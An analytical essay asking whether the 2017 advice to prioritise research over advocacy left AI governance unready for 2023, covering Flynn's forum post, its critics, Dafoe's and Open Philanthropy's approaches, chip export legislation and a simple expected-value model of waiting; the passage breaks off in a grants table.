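# Did putting research before advocacy leave AI governance unready in 2023?

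## The field, the advice and what being ready means

AI governance is the study and practice of shaping how people develop and use artificial intelligence through norms, institutions, laws and policy. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) uses the term both for the norms and institutions that shape how developers build and deploy AI, and for the research and policy work that aims for a good outcome.

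In 2017, some people in AI governance who worried most about extreme risks advised their colleagues to clarify the questions before pressing for specific policies. Carrick Flynn, then at the University of Oxford, argued that with so much still uncertain, an early law could be misguided and hard to undo. Five years later, governments wanted proposals within months, and people in the field still dispute whether the advice had left them with too little to offer.

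### Two parts of one field

Most people in AI governance work on harms that AI systems already cause or could soon cause, such as surveillance, loss of privacy, and biased decisions about jobs, loans and criminal sentences. The long-term-risk community is a much smaller part of the field, made up of the researchers, organisations and funders mainly concerned with extreme harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction.

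Four organisations recur in the field's history. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed within FHI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, fits the description of the field least well because much of its staff works on ordinary national-security questions. Open Philanthropy, the main funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. People moved easily between these organisations. The Brookings biographical page *Carrick Flynn*, for example, lists him as a research fellow at CSET and the founding assistant director of GovAI.

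In the announcement of its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its funding of AI safety from 2015, "seven years before ChatGPT". This is the funder's own account of its record, but the date matters to the charge of unreadiness because a community with a committed funder and a head start of several years could not plead surprise in 2023 as easily as newcomers could.

The border between the two parts depends on what one thinks advanced AI will look like. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020), an earlier essay with the same main title, describes three possibilities. In the superintelligence picture, one or a few AI agents far surpass human beings, so it makes sense to concentrate on the laboratories most likely to build them. In the ecology picture, many systems and services act side by side. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, which shifts wages, military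 power and the cost of surveillance without any single machine gaining control. The more weight the last two pictures deserve, the more the outcome depends on existing institutions, and the more the community needs specialists in competition law or international security. Someone who held only the superintelligence picture had less reason to build relationships with legislators. Dafoe wanted the community to become a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, and warned against an isolated "Island".

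### Frontier models, compute and evaluations

Many of the proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it by 2026.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate for large language models is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

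A compute threshold is a rule that applies to a model once its training has used more than a set number of FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ would not cover the model just described, but would cover one with twice as many parameters trained on the same data. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because developers can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better methods allow models to reach the same capability with less compute.

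In a model evaluation, testers give the model tasks to learn whether it can, for instance, help someone break into a computer network, or whether it follows its instructions under pressure. Success proves that the model has the capability, but it may fail only because the testers did not find the right way to draw the capability out. Some proposals combine the two tools, using a compute threshold to select the models and an evaluation to determine what the developer must do next.

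### From research to a bill

Research establishes what a problem is and which remedies might work. Policy development turns a remedy into a request that specifies who must do what, by when and under whose authority. Advocacy is work to get a decision-maker to adopt the measure, through meetings, drafting, lobbying, coalitions and public campaigns. Drafting is part of both policy development and advocacy, since the wording often changes as people are persuaded.

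One idea has passed through all three. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers send them there through third countries. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares ways of checking where a chip is after its sale and favours measuring delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *c* × *t*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther from the server.

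IAPS expected such a system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, attributes a higher estimate to the same institute, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The two estimates conflict, although a demonstration on Nvidia chips ran on Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests that the larger cost is avoidable. Both sums are small compared with the trade in question, but a legislator's staff would need to know which one to defend.

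The legal text came in May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and members of both parties brought a matching bill to the House. As quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, it would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on covered chips before export. It doesn't specify a method, only that it be feasible on the day of enactment. Exporters would also have to report violations, such as disabled tracking. An engineering comparison does not settle what deadlines, duties and discretion a law should include.

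Advocates then made the case in other terms. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page, opens with national security and the Chinese military, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, answers Nvidia's objections, and comes to the timing method only near the end. According to Transformer, two industry bodies on the opposing side, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to reconsider the tracking requirements. They also called for a review of technical feasibility, which is a research question, before any legislation.

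The bill changed as it moved through Congress. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a lighter form that did not require companies to fit location tracking and accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, unnamed people familiar with the talks told Maggie Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill, which was not yet law, then called for either location tracking or a system for monitoring inventory. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

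Even with a published design, powerful sponsors and an organised campaign, the idea had not become law after about nineteen months in Congress. A field that starts work on a measure only when a government asks for it is therefore likely to be late.

### Policy windows

A policy window is a limited period in which decision-makers are unusually willing to adopt new measures. The political scientist John Kingdon, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, observed that these windows tend to favour people who already have a solution and are looking for a problem to attach it to. Events open windows more often than arguments do. ZDNet Korea, for example, attributes the committee's vote on the chip bill to an indictment shortly beforehand, in which a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro was charged over shipments of Nvidia chips to China.

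OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 created a much larger opportunity to influence AI policy. Ministers, legislators and journalists could now try a technology that most of them had only read about, and during 2023 governments began to ask what they should do about it.

### Four parts of readiness

To be ready for a moment like 2023, a field needs an agreed direction, worked-out measures, drafted legal text, and people and allies who can advance the proposals. A field can have only some of these, and each leaves different evidence.

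A field has direction when its members agree on intermediate goals, meaning policies or other outcomes that people pursue because these should raise the odds of a good long-run result from advanced AI. Surveys are the natural way to look for such agreement. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people considered knowledgeable about the long-term side of the field in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT, and 107 replied. Answers clustered around the same few policies would indicate a direction, while widely scattered answers, or many respondents unsure whether a policy would help or harm, would indicate none. Even clustered answers need careful interpretation, because people can all approve of a policy but disagree about which one to push first, and because more than half of those invited did not answer.

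A measure counts as worked out when someone has specified whom it binds, what triggers it, what it costs and what happens after a breach, so "fund safety research" does not qualify. Evidence of readiness would be measures worked out in this detail before officials asked for them. *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review, found more organised literature on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, which tentatively suggests that few such measures existed. But the review also warns that a significant part of the field's key work is unpublished, and puts its own coverage at 70% at best on many questions. A gap in the published record is therefore weak evidence by itself, and what people produced when officials asked is a better test.

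Legal text is the easiest part of being ready to check. It exists if a legislator's staff could paste it into a bill, with definitions, a deadline and a responsible agency, as with the sentence on chips above. A report's list of recommendations does not count, because officials would still have to turn it into legal text.

Staff lists, lobbying registers, records of meetings with officials, and the names of sponsors and coalition partners help show whether there were enough people and allies. Partners from the larger field count as allies, because a proposal that civil-rights groups or consumer organisations also support reaches offices that a small community cannot reach alone. The clearest sign of a shortage is a sound proposal that has no sponsor.

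Dafoe set a different standard for readiness in 2020. He predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", and he thought the useful preparation was to build competence, capacity and credibility so that experts could form a plan when the time came. He guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research came from trained people, connections and authority rather than from the written answers. His example was the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells imagined it in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee the need for global control, but the outcome of the attempt at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on disputes with the Soviet Union, technical details and a handful of individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on the expertise of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, and in Dafoe's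 telling Bernard Baruch then distorted it and advocated it badly.

By that standard, having no policies drafted in 2022 was not a failure, provided that the right people had access to those in power. The argument is persuasive for treaties between rivals, which depend heavily on circumstances at the time. It is weaker for a domestic requirement to report large training runs, which a lawyer could draft in advance and amend later. It is also hard to check whether people without a plan are ready until someone asks them for one.

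### Three answers

Critics of the 2017 advice say that it left the field unready. They argue that people who waited for clarity had no measures or contacts to offer when officials called, and that others with their own interests took their place. This criticism assumes that policy work in 2018 would have produced something usable for models that nobody had yet built.

Defenders answer that restraint avoided early mistakes. Their main concern is lock-in, meaning that an early law or position tends to be hard to reverse. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a piece of career advice, tells newcomers to spend their first years learning, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", since it is easy to make things worse by accident. It refers to the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many well-meaning people can act alone.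 The person who most overrates a plan is the most likely to act on it, so bad plans go ahead more often than they would if the group's typical judgement decided. To be convincing, this defence needs examples of measures that the community would plausibly have pressed for in 2018 and that would have done harm by 2023. It must also account for the laws that other people passed in the meantime, which are just as hard to reverse.

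Others hold that ideas were never the main shortage. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and reports that industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission on AI in 2023 as civil society did. Meetings measure access rather than influence, and civil society is far broader than the long-term-risk community, but this is the kind of imbalance we would expect if the view were right. Its proponents can still fault the 2017 advice for steering people away from advocacy. They disagree with the critics about what a well-connected advocate would have found in early 2023. The critics think there was little to offer policymakers, while proponents of this view think there were usable proposals that lacked a sponsor.

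## 2017: the argument for research before policy

On 27 September 2017 Carrick Flynn posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Flynn wrote for people who already wanted to work on AI because of its possible effect on the far future. He had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, but he wrote in a personal capacity. Most of the post is career advice, and part of it advertises jobs at FHI. The case for holding back from policy takes up one paragraph and two endnotes.

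### From tangled questions to stalled policy

Flynn distinguished AI strategy research from AI policy implementation. Strategy research studies how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI, and implementation means carrying out a strategy in governments, companies and non-profit organisations. His definition of implementation includes lobbying, communications and allocating funds, so it covers most of advocacy.

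Flynn thought slow progress in strategy research was holding up implementation. A strategy for advanced AI depends on questions such as whether one power or several will hold the most capable systems, how the technology will develop, how rival states could come to trust each other, and how openly researchers should publish. The answers depend on one another, and most of the questions lie outside established disciplines. Until they are answered, nobody can say which direction policy should take, so there is no sound way to choose between concrete measures, and lobbyists and officials have no proposals to promote or carry out. Flynn concluded that implementation was "mostly stalled", and in his summary he described many areas of concrete policy research as on hold too.

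Ben Garfinkel, who commented on the draft, gave an example of a tangled question: how might AI develop, and how would the policy implications differ between scenarios? Progress could be steady and piecemeal, as in the industrial revolution, or a breakthrough could take systems from roughly the level of 2017 to well beyond human ability. Garfinkel suggested that with a good list of scenarios, researchers could say that a policy would help in two of them but not in a third. He didn't think the field could do this yet. For example, a national AI laboratory might keep the result under public control if capability jumped suddenly, but if progress were gradual, its main effect might be to prompt rival governments to build their own.

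Flynn called the work of sorting out such questions disentanglement research. He meant research in a "pre-paradigmatic" area, where people have not yet agreed on the core concepts, questions and methods. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Disentanglement research*, last edited in 2022, keeps his definition. He took Nick Bostrom as his model, and in a forum comment he added Thomas Schelling in nuclear security and Ronald Coase in economics. He thought that very good analytic philosophy came closest to this kind of work. Disentanglement research produces questions that other researchers can take up. Jade Leung, another reader of the draft, suggested that the product might be, for instance, a model of one part of the field that sets out its variables and how they connect.

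This was a shaky foundation for a plan. Flynn wrote that he had tried such research and failed, that he had no idea what made people good at it, and that past success was the only good sign of talent for it. The later steps of the plan therefore had to wait for a rare kind of work that nobody knew how to teach or schedule, and Flynn gave no test for when the strategic picture would be clear enough to act on. One reader searched the websites of FHI and another research institute for the term, found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. By Flynn's account, people who read the draft accepted that this kind of research existed, but some questioned how central it was. They also disagreed about how many well-defined questions the field already had, and how far answering those would take it towards sound policy.

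### Lock-in

Governments act on best guesses all the time, so slow research alone is not a reason to keep quiet. Flynn's reason was lock-in, which he called path dependence. He wrote that it is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of a recent one, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop it. The arms race is the stronger example because no government can end one alone, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad domestic law, though doing so takes time and loses it some credibility.

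Flynn listed some choices on which he thought the right recommendation was unclear:

- whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser
- whether there should be a national AI laboratory
- whether government should spend more on AI research
- how to regulate lethal autonomous weapons
- whether there should be strict liability for AI accidents, so that the responsible party pays even without having been careless

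Other people were going to settle some of these questions anyway. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Flynn recommended to his readers, was published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It classed algorithmic bias and liability for driverless cars as short-term policy, and the risks of far more advanced systems as long-term policy, but conceded that the distinction was "not very solid". A court that decides who pays when a driverless car crashes may set a precedent for later systems, so path dependence on liability could begin while the long-term-risk community was still studying the question.

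People who lack evidence can often fall back on rules of thumb, such as that competition is healthy, but Flynn distrusted such rules in AI policy. He had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible cases that openness, antitrust law, government regulation and wide attention to the problems of AI might do harm, and that invasive surveillance, corporate concentration and weaker cybersecurity might help. He found all these arguments counter-intuitive, and stressed that the people making them were exploring possibilities, not stating firm positions. If it is unclear whether a policy helps or harms, campaigning for it is a gamble. But clever people can construct a plausible case against almost any policy, so the existence of such a case doesn't show that the policy is as likely to harm as to help.

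Flynn reported a "wide consensus in the community" against acting or proposing concrete policy prematurely. He was well placed to know, as he thanked twelve people for comments on drafts, including Allan Dafoe, the policy researcher Miles Brundage and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, though he warned readers not to treat any of them as endorsing the post. His most thorough critic in the comments also took the consensus for granted, which makes his report more credible. Still, nobody had measured how many people agreed, and since hardly anyone favours acting prematurely, people could share the consensus and disagree about whether a given proposal was premature.

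### Three or four recommendations

Flynn thought three recommendations to governments were robust despite the uncertainty: funding safety research, committing to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoiding arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, funding intergovernmental research projects in fairly neutral countries, with open membership and a strong commitment to the same principle. One reviewer warned him that the claim might be controversial.

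The list contains no worked-out measure, and "avoid arms races" states an outcome but not how to achieve it. Brundage made much the same point in a comment that Flynn printed, writing that we "know" arms races are probably bad, but that there are many ways to avoid or soften them and nobody yet knew the best. He worried that big new projects could leak information and politicise the subject. He suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers, with money or access to hardware, on condition that they opened themselves to inspection.

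Brundage offered this only as an illustration, and he thought detailed proposals were unlikely to be robust so early. Yet his alternative is the start of a policy, since it specifies a party, a benefit and a condition. Someone could have spent 2018 working out what inspectors would need to see and how large a subsidy would attract a developer, without lobbying anyone. Policy design could evidently have begun before the strategic questions were settled, though a design from 2018 might have suited the models of 2023 poorly.

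### Preparing to mobilise

Flynn expected that most of his readers, however able, would find no direct way to contribute for the time being. He told them to stay informed, gain skills and credentials, and get into positions of influence, above all in the US federal government, but also in technology companies, think tanks, party politics, political staff jobs and lobbying. He advised anyone who might have a talent for disentanglement to pick a hard question, attempt it and send in the result.

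FHI also lacked managers and administrators. It had four operations posts to fill within months, and Flynn thought such shortages made the research bottleneck worse. One reviewer described the problem as circular, because the field desperately needed new institutions to house strategy work but could not know which to build until it had answered more of the foundational questions.

Flynn wanted people in advocacy careers, in place to lobby, but he wanted them to wait before lobbying for particular measures. He wrote that there might be "a very narrow window of time" that called for a massive and sophisticated mobilisation, so he considered being ready to act at short notice extremely valuable.

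Flynn thought people would mobilise once research had clarified the questions, and would then have to act quickly because little time would remain. The length of this window would depend on how quickly the research advanced and how soon advanced AI arrived. The windows Kingdon described differ somewhat, because they can open before the experts have finished. Flynn did not say what to do if a government asked for proposals while the questions were still unclear.

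His plan worked towards two of the four parts of readiness, using research to find a direction and careers to supply people. Worked-out measures and legal text had to wait for the direction. He said little about allies. He hoped AI policy would become a sub-community within effective altruism and a self-reinforcing career network, but he did not discuss coalitions with civil-rights or consumer groups.

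### Policy research left out

Before the post was published, Leung asked where policy research belonged. She meant the study of which mechanisms could best realise a strategy, done before anyone starts to build alliances and negotiate. Flynn called this an important gap in his terminology and included her comment in an endnote, but he did not change the terminology.

In the same endnote, Flynn quoted a draft by Dafoe that already had room for that work. The draft compared the field to building a new city. The technical landscape covers inputs such as the price and strength of steel, and politics covers the motives of developers, residents and businesses. Governance involves proposing the ideal masterplan, and policy involves crafting the measures that get the city built.

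The omission may have been only a matter of labels, because Flynn did list law and policy among the kinds of expertise that strategy research needed. But people choose careers partly by labels. A lawyer who read the post in 2017 and wanted to draft a licensing rule for AI developers would have read about disentanglement, lobbying and government posts, but found little about the work she wanted to do.

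### Objections from readers

The fullest objection came from a commenter called klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of policymaking in Washington. klevanoff agreed with most of the post and granted that an ill-conceived early move makes later correction harder, but thought the same reasoning counted against staying silent. Other people's early choices would also shape later ones, and most of those people care less about rigour and welfare. Those who make recommendations early also gain standing, which tends to bring later influence even where the policies themselves are easy to reverse. A community that waits could therefore reach the right answer after officials have become used to listening to others.

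klevanoff supported this with signs that the subject would not stay neglected. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and top officials were carrying it out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had an AI programme and was hiring. Policymakers who had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks that month on the strategic importance of AI. If AI strategists did nothing, klevanoff expected "less considered policy" rather than no policy. Legislatures did go on to adopt AI measures well before ChatGPT, so the forecast was right about the direction of events. Whether the long-term-risk community could have improved those measures is a separate matter.

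klevanoff saw other advantages in starting early. The first people to explain AI to officials could present it as a matter of safety before others presented it as a matter of military advantage. Once an idea is public, both supporters and opponents look for its flaws, and they usually have time to find them because research seldom becomes policy overnight. Reversible mistakes made early also teach lessons that would do more harm to learn later. klevanoff admitted that nobody may know in advance which mistakes are reversible, and suggested research on that. klevanoff asked the community to decide how much uncertainty it would accept before it made proposals, but did not call for immediate action.

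Another commenter, WillPearson, replied to klevanoff with a compromise. Politicians were preparing for narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) and the job losses it might cause. They assumed that general AI was more than twenty years away. People worried about general AI could work on those nearer problems, build a reputation and stay in touch with the researchers, so that officials would already know them when clearer advice came. This would have brought contacts without early commitments on advanced AI, but it would have meant spending years on something else.

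A commenter on Flynn's post who knew the medical establishment doubted the method. Ten clever effective altruists who sat down to list every hypothesis about that establishment would produce nonsense, the commenter wrote, and someone with years of experience could refute it in minutes. Because AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, which are just as complex, the commenter advised people to spend the waiting time working with or inside such institutions. Flynn gave similar career advice, but in Flynn's plan the official in Washington waits for researchers to find a direction, while the commenter thought the official's experience would help to find it.

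Another comment questioned whether the bottleneck would ever end. The commenter compared foreseeing every pitfall of a policy to foreseeing every pitfall of an AI design, but wrote that people are more likely to get a chance to correct a policy. Some useful interventions might also have to happen within one to five years. It could be better to start, watch the results and adjust. This approach would suit a reporting rule, because a regulator can see within a year whether companies file reports and whether the reports are useful. It is much less suited to measures against a catastrophe, because the catastrophe itself might be the first clear evidence that the measures had failed.

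Gruetzemacher (2018) took up the objection in a conference paper, *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*. A wicked problem is a social planning problem, such as tax reform or poverty, with no definitive formulation and no rule for when to stop working on it. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber formally set out the term in 1973. Climate change is "super wicked" because time is also running out, there is no central authority, the people trying to end the problem help to cause it, and the public gives too little weight to the future. Gruetzemacher put AI strategy in the same class or beyond it.

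If he was right, the clear strategic picture Flynn was waiting for might never come. But the classification also supports caution, because Rittel and Webber held that every attempt at a wicked problem counts and that the planner "has no right to be wrong". Gruetzemacher suggested settling for a good enough answer where the best one would take too many resources. That gives policy work a possible starting point, if someone can define what is good enough.

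His direct criticism of Flynn was narrower. He argued that telling motivated people to stay out of strategy research "could be dangerous", because those who ignored the advice would carry on without guidance or proper review, and might create lock-in themselves. Flynn had invited readers to attempt the research, so the criticism only partly applies to him. But it does identify a weakness in any general appeal for restraint, which is that cautious people are the most likely to follow it.

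### "No longer endorsed"

Flynn did not answer these objections on the forum. Two of the eight comments posted under the username carrickflynn are on this post, the one about Schelling and Coase and a note about formatting. Three years after publication, a reader asked him for an update on disentanglement and on openings in the field, and he did not reply there.

The words "(No longer endorsed)" now appear above Flynn's summary, with no date or explanation. Flynn had written at the start of the post that he would not be surprised if his views changed. But the post also lists expired vacancies and describes a tiny field that soon grew, and either would be reason enough to disown it. Critics of the advice therefore cannot fairly treat the label as an admission that waiting was a mistake.

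### When waiting pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a group in 2017 must decide whether to press for strict liability for AI accidents now or to study the matter first. If it acts now, it is right with chance *p* and gains *G*, and otherwise it is wrong and loses *L*. The expected value of acting early is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If the group waits, research raises its chance of being right to *q*. But with chance *c* the policy window closes before the group can act, and it then gains and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is

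(1 − *c*) × [*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*].

Let *p* be 0.6, *q* be 0.8, and *G* and *L* both be 1. Acting early is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if the window stays open, so it is worth 0.6 × (1 − *c*) overall. Waiting is worth more than acting early if *c* is below 2/3. In the table, one number changes at a time.

| Case | Value of acting early | Value of waiting if the window stays open | Waiting wins if *c* is |
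|---|---|---|---|
| *G* = *L* = 1, *q* = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | below 2/3 |
| Errors are cheap: *L* = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | below 1/3 |
| Errors are costly: *L* = 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | anything below 1 |
| Research teaches little: *q* = 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.30 | below 1/3 |

The lock-in argument depends on the size of *L*. If a bad law is easy to amend, *L* is small and the group should be reluctant to wait. If the law is nearly permanent, waiting can be right even when the group will probably miss its chance. But good laws are hard to reverse too. Suppose that moving early doubles both the gain and the loss in the first case, while the stakes of moving late stay the same. Acting early is then worth 0.4, and waiting is better only if *c* is below 1/3. Permanence alone therefore does not favour delay. A defender of waiting also has to show that an early attempt is too likely to produce a bad law, or that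 a bad law would do more harm than a good one would do good.

klevanoff's objection changes what happens when the window closes. If other people then pass a worse law, the group does not end up at zero. Let that outcome cost 0.5 in the first case, and the chance of missing the window at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from about 67% to about 36%. The doubt about whether disentanglement would ever finish concerns *q*, and if research teaches nothing, waiting never wins in the first case.

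Nobody in 2017 had a good estimate of *c*. Flynn believed the window might be very narrow, which implies a high *c*. That counts against waiting, unless preparation lowers *c*. His career advice would help, because people already in influential posts can move faster. They would move faster still if they already had a measure and a draft, and a group can write both without lobbying for either, with little risk of lock-in.

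## 2018 to 2022: how the advice shaped funding and careers

Between 2018 and 2022, the long-term-risk community's main funder and its best-known governance research group did roughly what Flynn had recommended. They put money and people into research, training and careers, and little into advocacy. It is harder to say whether they did so because of his advice, since some of their reasons predated his post.

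### An agenda made of questions

In August 2018 Dafoe, by then the director of GovAI, published a research agenda for AI governance in three parts. The first, the technical landscape, covers how fast AI may progress, how to measure and forecast that progress, and how hard it will be to make advanced systems safe. The second, AI politics, covers the aims of governments, firms, researchers and the public, and the conflicts between them, including arms races. The third, ideal governance, covers the values and institutions that people would choose for a world with advanced AI.

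Going by the table of contents, the technical part is about 19 pages long, the political part 14 and the part on ideal governance 4, with about a page on institutions and mechanisms. Dafoe told readers not to expect strong advice about which work to prioritise, and called this a deliberate choice. He was willing to advise individuals, but thought the community had a vast range of work to do and that people should specialise according to their strengths and interests.

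He did have a crisis in mind, in which a leading laboratory concluded that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability in fields such as persuasion or cyber operations within 6 to 24 months. In the agenda, he asked what advice researchers could then give to laboratories, governments and the public, and what arrangements would keep countries from racing, and he left these questions for others to answer.

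Flynn had quoted a draft by Dafoe that included a further part, policy, which meant crafting the measures themselves. The 2018 agenda leaves this part out, which is odd because its abstract says that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for policy guidance. Dafoe concluded from this that research was urgent, but it would also have justified hiring a few people to write policy proposals.

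### Research as preparation

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe wrote that heads of state, generals, chief executives, activists or AI researchers would at some point make decisions that matter a great deal. He expected research to do good by supplying assets that improve those decisions. Besides written answers, these assets include a shared understanding of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

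Dafoe used the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable only for the written answers it produces. This view suits applied research on a well-defined problem, such as a search for a COVID-19 vaccine. He thought it was popular partly because researchers have to promise funders something concrete and need publications for their careers. The field-building model also includes the benefits to the people involved. They gain expertise and authority and get to know each other, and senior researchers can train junior ones, judge their ability and place them in jobs. Dafoe guessed that the product model leaves out 80% of the value of AI governance research. He thought written results made up a larger share of the value of technical safety research, but still less than half. He offered no measurements for either estimate, and he ran an institute that stood to gain if funders agreed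 with him.

He still wanted researchers to aim for good papers, because that is how people gain expertise and standing. He compared this to basic science, where governments choose projects on their merits but justify the spending by the trained people and new companies it produces.

His main evidence against writing plans many years ahead was the failed attempt at nuclear control in 1945 and 1946. Even someone who knew in advance how the bomb would work could not have planned for the bargaining over Eastern Europe, the espionage, the rules of the new United Nations or the temperaments of Truman and Stalin. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, almost scuttled the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Because he controlled the information about the weapons, he was also able to convince American leaders that their monopoly would last a long time. But the example also supports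 the view that advocacy matters, because Baruch argued poorly for the report and more research would not have fixed that.

In a note, Dafoe conceded that written answers matter more once a problem comes into focus, becomes urgent and needs a written solution. His extreme example was drafting the constitution of an important new institution. In 2023, governments asked for written solutions at short notice. A defender of the field can therefore use his theory to excuse a late start on drafting, but not a lack of drafts once the requests arrived. Dafoe did not say how anyone would recognise when to shift to drafting.

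GovAI's work fitted the theory. An abstract on GovAI's website describes much of AI governance as preparation for a "constitutional moment", an opportunity to create long-lasting institutions. In its annual report, GovAI (2020) listed nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. That year they produced two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus and five opinion pieces or blog posts.

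### Grants that might do harm

Open Philanthropy had a more specific reason for holding back. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that for many policy goals, he could not tell whether success would be good or bad in the long run. He called this "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might make politics less zero-sum by raising growth, or it might leave too little time to solve the safety problems.

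He worked through an example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. Now suppose that the chance of doing nothing is only 40%, and that there is a 20% chance of 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units,

at $50,000 per unit. The riskier grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each unit of benefit costs twice as much, and that may be more than the funder is willing to pay.

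This is a reason to prefer other grants, but it does not show that advocacy would have done net harm. It also applies to some of the alternatives. Someone placed in government by a fellowship will eventually push for some policy, and if nobody knows which policies help, nobody knows whether that person's influence will help or harm. Muehlhauser could answer that people can change their minds as they learn, whereas a law stays the same until someone amends it.

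He described four kinds of work that Open Philanthropy paid for instead:

- research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would help
- research and advocacy for the few goals he had come to favour, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that advanced systems are safe
- field-building, including scholarships and career advice
- training and advice for governments and companies

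Advocacy was therefore on the list, but only for a few goals. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals to publish because his expectations about them kept changing.

Muehlhauser's post opens with an example of success that involved far less hesitation. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for work on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Carter then stayed behind with the senators' staff to draft the legislation, and by Nunn's account a group of senators reached a consensus within about three to four weeks. The resulting programme helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Carter had all four parts of readiness, including sponsors and the ability to write legal text on the spot.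 Muehlhauser told the story only to show how much technology governance can achieve, but it also gives a fair picture of what the long-term-risk community would lack if it never moved beyond research.

In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote again, this time speaking for himself and addressing readers who already shared his concern for the far future. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other experienced people and found very little consensus, perhaps less than a few years earlier. They disagreed even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of extinction. He and several others had tried to clarify the strategy, but he was not sure they had made much progress. This was a problem for Flynn's plan, which relied on such research to end the wait. Muehlhauser nevertheless gave similar career advice, telling people to build skills and credibility for an "AI crunch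 time", which he thought would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century.

A commenter who had helped governments with long-term decisions was surprised to hear that so many had tried. The commenter had recently asked people at GovAI, CSET and other groups about gaps in research, and had heard repeatedly that nobody was doing policy research, or that it was another organisation's job. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of private work on intermediate goals over the years, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree with it. If he was right, the community did more work than it published, but private work that persuades few colleagues would still be of little use to a minister.

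### Where the money went

Muehlhauser listed every grant that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance, with a rough guess at how much of each grant served that purpose. The table shows the number of grants by year.

| Year | Grants listed | Grants more than 90% for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
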